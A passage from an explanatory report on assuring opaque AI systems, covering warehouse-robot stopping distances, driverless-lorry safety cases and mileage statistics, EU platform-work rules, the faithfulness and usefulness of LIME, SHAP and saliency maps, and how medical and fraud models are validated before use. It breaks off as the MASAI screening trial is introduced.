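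1. how far the person could walk before the robot has stopped;
2. how far the robot moves before it starts to brake;
3. how far it moves while braking;
4. an allowance for an outstretched arm and for measurement errors.

Suppose a robot is moving towards a person at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.1 seconds to react and stops 0.4 seconds after that. If the controller can't measure the person's speed, it uses an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second. The person could cover 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in those 0.5 seconds. The robot travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.3 metres while braking. With an allowance of 0.25 metres, the minimum distance between them is 1.5 metres.

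If the person is only 1.2 metres away, the controller overrides the planner. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot brakes in 0.2 seconds, and the minimum distance falls to 0.88 metres. The robot can therefore continue at that speed, but it has to stop if the person comes closer than 0.88 metres.

Mobile carts have their own standard, ISO 3691-4, which likewise requires them to detect people in their path and stop in time. Engineers often design this safety function to performance level d, which means less than one chance in a million of a dangerous failure per hour of operation. Nobody could support such a figure for the neural network that plans the carts' movements.

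The distance rule prevents collisions but does not affect how fast people have to work beside the robots. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compares Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were 40% less common in the robotic warehouses, but less severe ones were 77% more common. The researchers point to a faster pace and more repetitive work, because robots bring the shelves to workers who used to walk between them.

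A December 2024 report by a US Senate committee led by Senator Bernie Sanders describes an internal Amazon study that also linked the pace of work to injuries. According to the report, Amazon did not adopt the study's recommendation to relax discipline for slow work. Amazon disputes the report's account. If the committee is right, Amazon had the evidence it needed to limit the pace of work, and understanding the planning software would have added little.

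### Safety cases for driverless lorries

Stopping is usually the safe response for a warehouse robot. A lorry that stops dead in the fast lane may cause the crash it was trying to avoid, so a developer has to show that the vehicle responds safely in a huge variety of situations. The usual way to organise this is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It has three parts:

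- A claim states what must be true, for example that the lorry reaches a safe stop after a tyre bursts.
- An argument explains why the evidence would establish the claim, for example that the tests cover every tyre position, the full range of speeds and loads, and wet roads.
- Evidence consists of the results themselves, such as track tests, simulations and inspection records.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should address. The developer has to consider a long list of hazards, justify leaving any out, and track measurements after launch that could prove a claim wrong. The standard also calls for an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a technology or a minimum number of test miles. Compliance is voluntary in the United States, where a company does not need federal approval of its driving software before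 putting a lorry on the road.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, published its Safety Case Framework in 2021. Its main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, they remain safe when something fails, the company keeps improving them, they withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company itself is trustworthy. Each of these is broken into narrower claims that engineers can support with evidence. The framework is public, but most of the evidence is not, so outsiders can judge whether Aurora has chosen the right claims but not whether the evidence supports them.

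Aurora also builds output checks into the driving software. It says that learned components propose and rank possible manoeuvres within fixed rules, such as stopping at a red light. In April 2022, a lorry from another developer, TuSimple, suddenly turned left on a motorway in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier, with a safety driver on board. According to the Wall Street Journal, an internal report found that the lorry had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. The company blamed human error. A simple check that rejected any command more than a fraction of a second old would have prevented the turn, and it would not have required anyone to understand how the software had produced the command.

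Aurora (2025) says it must finish, or "close", a safety case before a new type of lorry can haul freight without an observer. But other companies need not accept the safety case's conclusion. A couple of weeks after Aurora started driverless deliveries in May 2025, the lorry maker Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora attributed the request to prototype parts in the vehicles. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous lorries (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026). Meanwhile, Aurora has had lorries from another maker, International, converted for its second-generation system.

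A competitor, Kodiak, said in September 2026 that its safety case for long-haul driving was 93% complete and that it would start driverless operations by the end of the year, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports. The percentage measures progress on the safety case, not how much of the risk is gone. The unfinished 7% could contain the claims that are hardest to prove.

### How many miles would prove it

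It might seem simpler to let the lorries drive and count the crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long that would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If a driverless fleet has *F* deaths per mile, the probability that it completes *n* miles without one is about *e*^(−*Fn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, a developer needs enough miles that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through them without a death:

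*n* = ln(20) ÷ *F* = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person dies along the way, that distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate must be based on roughly 96 deaths.

Aurora's lorries had driven more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to the company's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The table compares that distance with RAND's requirements.

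| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Multiple of 250,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 1,100 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 16 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 6 |

*Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the company claims a perfect safety record over this distance. That is encouraging but weak evidence. At the human crash rate, a fleet would average about half a crash in 250,000 miles and have a 62% chance of none. RAND's rates also cover all vehicles and roads, while Aurora's lorries drive mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, so a crash-free record is even less surprising.

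The conditions were favourable too. Aurora (2026) says that bad weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, and that its newer software can handle rain, fog and heavy wind. Many of the lorries also still carried an observer. Jacobs counted 30 lorries in Aurora's fleet in early 2026, ten of which ran without a driver.

The fleet should now add miles faster. Aurora expected to have more than 200 lorries by the end of 2026. If each drove 12 hours a day at 60 miles an hour, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five years. But Aurora released four versions of its software between April 2025 and February 2026, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. The company says it ran more than four million tests before approving the fourth version. Such tests can include dangers that a lorry might not meet in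 years of driving, but simulated tests are only as good as their simulation of traffic and sensors.

Independent figures on the safety of driverless vehicles are scarce. The American truckers' association OOIDA complained to the Department of Transportation that "mostly voluntary federal reporting requirements" leave the public uninformed about it, according to the association's magazine, Land Line. Federal rules do require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but not the corresponding miles driven, without which nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. OOIDA's members would lose work to driverless lorries, but its objection is sound.

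### Couriers and drivers managed by software

A delivery app's software may decide which courier gets an order, how much the order pays and who loses access to the app. A check on the software's output can enforce a minimum payment or a maximum shift, but it cannot establish whether a customer's complaint was true. To establish that, the company needs to give the courier the reason for its decision and have someone hear the reply.

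The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, including the main factors those systems consider and their relative importance. A worker can ask for an explanation of a significant decision and have a person review it, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) adds that platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or collect their personal data while they are off duty.

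The Directive also covers plans that are otherwise lawful but set a harmful pace, because platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This rule protects only people with an employment relationship, so employment status matters. National law must presume that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) lists automated monitoring and decision-making among those facts, so it becomes harder for a platform to treat couriers as self-employed as its app manages them more tightly.

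Most couriers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. At the end of November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law, according to Human Rights Watch. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, but a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so couriers in the other countries have to rely on existing national rules and the GDPR until their national laws take effect.

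Italy's data protection authority has already used the GDPR against the automated management of delivery riders. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery app Glovo, €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident and the company sent an automated message closing his account. The authority found that the company scored riders and assigned work automatically without properly ensuring that they could reach a person, give their side and contest a decision. It also found that the app had shared riders' locations with other companies, sometimes when they were not working. The authority ordered Foodinho to change these practices and banned it from using facial recognition to verify riders' identity.

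The Directive would make such a case easier to bring, because it states the duties towards riders in detail. But it covers only digital labour platforms. A driver employed by an ordinary parcel company may follow instructions from the same kind of software but would have to rely on the GDPR, national employment law and, once they apply, the AI Act's high-risk duties.

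## Whether explanations produced afterwards reduce the risk

European law obliges companies to explain some automated decisions about customers and couriers. Companies with opaque models usually turn to post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. If these explanations were accurate and people used them well, a hospital or bank could keep its opaque model and still catch outputs that rest on bad reasons. Researchers have tested whether the explanations match what the model does (known as faithfulness) and whether they help people make better decisions.

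### Heat maps, LIME and SHAP

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's score. One way to make one is occlusion, in which a program covers a small patch of the scan, runs the network again and records how far the score changes, then moves to the next patch. If covering part of the left lung cuts a cancer score from 0.8 to 0.3, that part gets a strong colour. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* describes this method for lung scans and its main drawback, that the network has to run many times for each image.

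Most other heat maps use gradients. A gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, calculates gradients for a late layer instead, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. Guided backpropagation works with pixels but sets negative values to zero during the backward pass.

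LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around a single case. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, describe the steps, which for a suspicious payment would look like this:

1. LIME creates thousands of variants of the payment by changing the amount, the device, the address and so on.
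2. The opaque model scores every variant.
3. LIME gives more weight to the variants that most resemble the original payment.
4. It fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum of a few features, to those scores.
5. The weights in the simple model serve as the explanation.

LIME explains case *x* with the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*). Here *f* is the opaque model, *π* weights variants of *x* by their closeness to *x*, *L* is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* on the weighted variants, and *Ω* penalises complexity in *g*. LIME draws the variants at random, so two runs on the same payment can give different explanations.

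SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a reference score and divides the difference between it and the payment's score among the features. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The share of feature *i* is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the total number of features. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when the features in *S* have this payment's values and the rest come from reference payments. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

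Suppose a fraud model uses two features, and the reference is an ordinary payment from a known device to a domestic address.

| Features taken from the suspicious payment | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| New device | 30 |
| Foreign delivery address | 20 |
| Both | 70 |

With two features, the first bracket is always ½:

- New device: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 20) = 35
- Foreign address: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 30) = 25

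The shares add up to 60, the difference between 10 and 70. But an analyst who sees "new device +35, foreign address +25" cannot tell that the new device alone adds only 20 points, the foreign address alone adds only 10, and the other 30 come from the combination.

The shares also depend on the reference payment. If it had also come from a new device, the starting score would be 30, the device would get 0 points and the address would get 40. Both explanations are correct for the same payment and model. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect on a public fraud dataset. SHAP's explanations of tree ensembles and neural networks changed when the reference contained only fraudulent payments instead of only honest ones, and the paper found no obvious standard reference for fraud.

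The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so 24 features give almost 17 million sets. SHAP programs therefore estimate each feature's share from a sample. Even so, Psychoula and colleagues needed 23 seconds to explain one random-forest score with 600 reference payments and 222 seconds with 4,000. LIME took about five seconds but imitated the model poorly on this dataset, which has many categories such as card type and email provider. Versions of SHAP written for one kind of model can be faster, but general-purpose versions this slow cannot explain a payment before the bank has to decide on it.

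### Whether the explanation matches the model

For years, people judged a heat map good if it looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading this can be in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the last. A fully randomised network retains nothing from its training, so a heat map that describes how the network reaches its output should change completely.

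Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed when researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed nearly the same however many layers they randomised. These latter maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

With other methods, a person looking at the result would have missed a change that was clear from a statistic. In one photograph of a bird, integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients over increasingly strong versions of the image) still showed the bird's outline after the team had randomised several groups of layers. By then, the ranking of the pixels from those that raised the score most to those that lowered it most had almost no correlation with the original ranking.

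Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. If a heat map for a CT scan stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the weight test because its result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, even a random network may react mainly to that object, so its map will look like the trained network's. The researchers built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. This result partly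 supports the method, but it doesn't justify judging maps by eye.

Developers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, which counts as a pass. A pass shows that a map depends on what the network has learned, but the map could still point to the wrong reason.

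Radiologists are more likely to ask whether a heat map points at the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely human experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often on average than the point chosen by the second group, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. Its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower on average than the second group's, but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

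Grad-CAM does worse on small lesions partly because its map is coarse. It stretches a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 143 pixels in each direction.

The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is more troubling. The network recognised them with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. To recognise devices this well, the network presumably responds to the devices themselves, so the map was probably highlighting the wrong place most of the time. If a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, a heat map might therefore reveal this on some scans but miss it on many others.

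Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a map can agree poorly with radiologists for two reasons. The network may be relying on the wrong part of the image, which the map is meant to show, or the network may be sound and the map wrong. They consider the second case worse, because a hospital might reject a good network over a faulty map.

*MedicalPatchNet* goes further and disputes that such comparisons measure faithfulness at all. A radiologist asked to mark an enlarged heart outlines the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges, so a map that correctly showed the edges would score badly. A map centred on a fracture would score well even if the network had relied on the metal marker in the corner of the image. The comparison is still useful to a radiologist whose software presents the map as a pointer to the disease, as many large vendors' products do.

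A more direct test of faithfulness keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much of the network's score remains. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that, in such a test on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and a random selection of the image scored 0.683. The researchers advised caution about the measure because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused than those of better-scoring methods. They may be right, but nobody has a set of correct explanations to show whether the map or the measure is at fault. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still lists instability and limited faithfulness among the failings of current methods.

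Explanations of fraud scores also disagree with each other. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods that explained the same model's scores on the same payments by listing the six most important features for each score. Across all the payments, LIME's lists included only 34 of the 111 available features, SHAP's included 89, and those from TreeInterpreter, a method for tree ensembles, included 107. The study then tested whether the lists helped fraud analysts.

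### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts to accept or decline real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's random forest had given all the payments mid-range scores, which are inconclusive, so a person normally decides. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Half the payments were fraudulent.

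Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but used the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%. They also used 500 payments in each condition, up from 200 or 300. The last column below gives the revenue the retailer would have lost through the analysts' mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

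| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Seconds per payment, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Seconds per payment, 15% fraud | Revenue lost, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
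| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With randomly chosen features | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the 2022 experiment, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correctness.

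The artificial fraud rate may explain part of the disagreement. Analysts who are used to mostly honest payments will approve too many when half the payments are fraudulent. In 2021, they caught only 36% of the frauds even when they saw no score.

Accuracy is as misleading here as in breast screening. At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the results in money. They valued a missed fraud at three times the payment, because the retailer loses the goods, pays charges and may attract more fraudsters. For an honest payment that an analyst declines, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth three times as much, which gives a cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. Missing a €100 fraud therefore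 costs €300 and declining an honest €100 payment costs €80, although accuracy counts each as one error.

The later experiment also let analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they can at work. It included sham explanations, some with randomly chosen features and some with useless ones, such as the last digits of an internet address. The analysts performed about as well with these as with the real explanations. If the real explanations had conveyed useful information about the payments, the analysts should have done better with them.

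Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% of the time with the score alone, yet LIME had the highest revenue loss in the table. That loss may be due to chance, but the analysts' added confidence did not come with better decisions.

Three analysts is a very small sample, even though they were the retailer's whole team for this work. The conditions came in a fixed order, first the data, then the score, then the explanations, so practice probably accounts for some of the time the score appeared to save. SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the sham ones were the last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. They received no feedback that could have taught them when an explanation deserved attention. Afterwards they suggested,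 among other things, showing how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments.

A study can also make explanations look useful by testing whether people understand a model's output, which is easier than testing whether they make better decisions. Saluja and colleagues explained a consultancy's sales forecasts with LIME and SHAP and found that the explanations greatly helped lay people understand the predictions. This does not show that the explanations would help anyone place better orders. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which how well people could predict a model's output from its explanations did not show whether those explanations helped them with the real task.

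### Doctors and a model with a known bias

Fraud analysts might miss a fault because the list of features they read hides it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians explanations that showed the fault. The clinicians were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

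Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model responded to old age, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

Compared with working without AI, clinicians were 2.9 percentage points more accurate with the standard model, and 4.4 points more accurate when they also saw explanations. With the biased models, they were 11.3 points less accurate without explanations and 9.1 points less accurate with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The University of Michigan, where several of the researchers work, reported the result in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Automation bias may partly explain why the explanations didn't help more. The maps themselves may also be part of the reason, because a coloured patch over a bone on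 one X-ray looks much like a harmless imprecision.

Studies can't show whether explanations reduce the risk unless they compare predictions with and without explanations. In a 2018 experiment that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery much better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the model's score alone might have helped them just as much.

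*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment that measured the effect of an explanation separately from that of the AI prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Only the gain from adding the prediction was statistically significant. The review rated just eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, so there is still little good evidence either way.

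### One patient or a thousand images

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They see thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they argue against making explainability a condition for using a model in care.

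The argument is that a doctor sees one scan and one map, and the map may be wrong without looking wrong. She could rely on it only if tests on many cases had shown that such maps are usually right, but similar tests could directly measure how often the diagnosis itself is right. Babic and colleagues made a related point in the journal Science in the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they warned that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression that one understands the model better. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that some experiments suggest explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

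Validation is also limited, because it measures average performance and a particular patient may be unusual. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it, but it finds present explanation methods unsatisfactory. The two sides therefore disagree less about today's heat maps than about whether hospitals should keep asking for better explanations.

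A better reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that developers can use explanations to look for faults across many cases. Suppose a method highlights the metal marker in 40% of X-rays when the network relies on it, and by mistake in 5% when the network doesn't. A doctor looking at one scan learns little, because even if the network relies on the marker, the map fails to highlight it 60% of the time. A developer who examines 500 scans will see about 200 highlighted markers if the network relies on them and about 25 if it doesn't. She can then swap the markers between scans and see whether the scores change, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 models. The maps help her choose what to swap, but the evidence of a fault comes from the change in scores.

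This works only if the method does not make the same mistake on every scan. A method that traces every sharp edge will highlight the marker in all 500 scans, whatever the network has learned. The randomisation tests therefore matter most to developers, and a method that fails them on realistic images is no use for finding faults. The experiments with analysts and clinicians have little bearing on this use, because the participants judged individual cases and were not asked to audit the model. Saporta and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting that heat maps have helped people develop and understand models but considering them too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

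Psychoula and colleagues suggest that developers of fraud models could use explanations to notice when a model's behaviour drifts. This is plausible because a feature that suddenly dominates thousands of explanations is easy to spot, but their experiments did not test it.

A customer who wants to contest a refusal needs a different kind of explanation, called a counterfactual. For example, a lender can tell her that the model would have accepted her with three years at her address instead of one, and anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the entry and running it again. Heat maps and SHAP values can't be checked as easily. People also seem to find counterfactuals easier to follow. In a 118-person experiment that the 2026 review rates highly, counterfactual versions of medical images did better than LIME and another heat-map method on understanding, trust and satisfaction.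 The participants were not medical experts, which limits what the result means for hospitals but matters less for customers, who are rarely experts either.

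## Testing a model before it is used

Because explanations of single outputs are unreliable, confidence in an opaque model has to rest mainly on tests. Developers and buyers usually start with stored cases, which cost little and put nobody at risk, and later move on to real patients or payments. A model can pass every early test and still fail in use, because each test leaves something out.

### Deciding what to measure

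Testers first define the model's purpose, including whom it will assess, at what threshold it will flag a case, and what happens to flagged cases. For example, "detects breast cancer" is too vague to test, but from "replaces the second of two readers for women aged 50 to 70 who attend screening every three years", testers can work out which women to include and whose performance to compare with the model's.

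Testers also have to choose the reference standard, which can greatly change the result. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography software on stored scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, a period that includes the next screening round. The numbers flagged in the table below are calculated from their percentages.

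| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the software | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 876 | 800 | 91.3% |
| Between screening rounds | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 198 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 1,082 | 54.1% |

A test limited to the first row would give the software a sensitivity of 91.3%, but it could not show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss, because that row includes only cancers they found. The software's 54.1% on the full count is a good result compared with the first human reader's 43.7%. Nobody could have reached 100%, because some of the later cancers would not have been visible on the earlier scan.

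The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* includes six studies that reported error rates for mammography software. Two counted only cancers found at screening, while four also counted those found in the following 12 or 24 months. A hospital that compares two products by their advertised sensitivities could easily be comparing figures based on different reference standards.

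Fraud teams face a similar choice when they decide how long to wait for reports. If a test ends after a week, a fraud that the cardholder notices later, on the monthly statement, counts as a legitimate payment.

### Held-out data and external validation

Developers then test the model on held-out data, which are cases they set aside before training, to see whether it has merely memorised its training cases. Related cases, such as mammograms of the same woman, must all go in either the training set or the test set, because a model trained on one of her mammograms may recognise her in another. Fraud teams should train the model on older payments and test it on newer ones, since the bank will use it on future payments.

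Held-out data become less useful the more often a team tests on them. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true sensitivity of 80%, and tests each on the same 100 cancers. Chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 87%, and a team that reports that score will unintentionally overstate the sensitivity by about 7 points. To avoid this, the team can keep a final set of cases and use it only once.

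External validation tests a model on data from places or periods that were not used to build it. It is the first test likely to expose a shortcut tied to particular hospitals. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, for example, tested Transpara version 1.7.0 on scans that no developer had used to train or test an AI model. Testing a whole population also prevents researchers from choosing unusually clear images.

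Even then, the results may leave out scans that the software cannot process. In the Australian study *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Transpara could not score 296 of 7,829 scans for technical reasons. Five of the women whose scans it could not score had cancer, two of them diagnosed only after the screening round. The analysis covered the other 7,533 scans, so any sensitivity calculated from it does not count these five cancers as misses. A hospital needs to know how often the software rejects scans and who reads them.

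### Small groups and altered inputs

An average over more than 100,000 women can hide a group for whom the software works badly, as the hip-fracture and chest-drain examples showed. Kelly and colleagues compared the software with the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no notable disparities.

The differences between scanners were more concerning. Performance was similar across three manufacturers, but on Hologic scanners, the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. A hospital that replaced the older model with the newer one, having checked only the manufacturer, would have expected far fewer recalls than it got.

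Small groups make such comparisons hard to read. The team required evidence that the software's sensitivity was no more than 5 percentage points below the first reader's. Two groups failed this requirement:

- In the most deprived tenth of areas, the software was 7 points more sensitive than the reader, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 10.3 points worse to 24.4 points better.
- Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points less sensitive. There were 1,132 of them, and at the average rate about 20 would have had cancer, so the whole difference may come down to a single tumour.

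Neither result shows whether the software fails these women or is safe for them. A larger sample would, but a hospital might need many years to collect it.

Stress tests can partly make up for missing cases. Testers change something that should not matter and see whether the score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. They might also brighten a scan slightly or, with a fraud model, delete the device information to imitate a failed data feed. Testers can use cases whose true answer nobody knows, because they compare the model's output with its own earlier output.

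However, testers can only try the changes they think of, so a stable score proves little if the model relies on something they didn't change. Editing an image may also make it unnatural in ways that people don't notice but that affect the model, so a jump in the score could be a reaction to the editing itself.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the hospital or company runs the model on live cases and records its output but doesn't act on it. This tests the model on current machines, patients and data connections without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

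Kelly and colleagues ran a trial at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with 9,266 women in the analysis. They had set the software's threshold using scans from 2016. In about the first two weeks, the software recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human readers recalled 3.8%. At the other service, the software recalled 12.3% (about 285 women) and the first human readers recalled 5.3% (about 123).

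The software was still as good at ranking scans with cancer above healthy ones, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the stored data and the live trial. The problem was the threshold, which no longer suited the scores. After the team adjusted it, the software's recall rate was 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, against 4.7% for the human readers at both. The rate at the second service was still about twice the human one, and the software there would have needed further work before anyone relied on its output.

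The trial also revealed a practical obstacle related to opacity. The national screening system's software required staff to enter a reason for each recall, and the AI did not supply one. The software also could not receive the AI's results automatically.

A silent trial usually contains too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. The London trial included 73 cancers found at screening, so a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. When only the software would have recalled a woman, nobody calls her back for tests, so researchers do not learn promptly whether she had cancer.

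Payment companies find out sooner whether a model's predictions were right. Ant International ran a silent trial of this kind when it compared three fraud models on live payments. But if the existing system blocks a payment, nobody learns whether it was fraudulent, so the company can't tell whether the new model judged it correctly. A silent trial tests a sales forecast almost completely, because the retailer can compare the forecast with actual sales, provided the product stayed in stock.

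A silent trial cannot show how people respond to the software's output. Radiologists may overlook a tumour because the software gave the scan a low score, or find one because the software marked it. Measuring these effects requires a trial in which staff use the software.

### MASAI, a trial of the whole workflow

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. The analysis excluded 19 of them. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been similar on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

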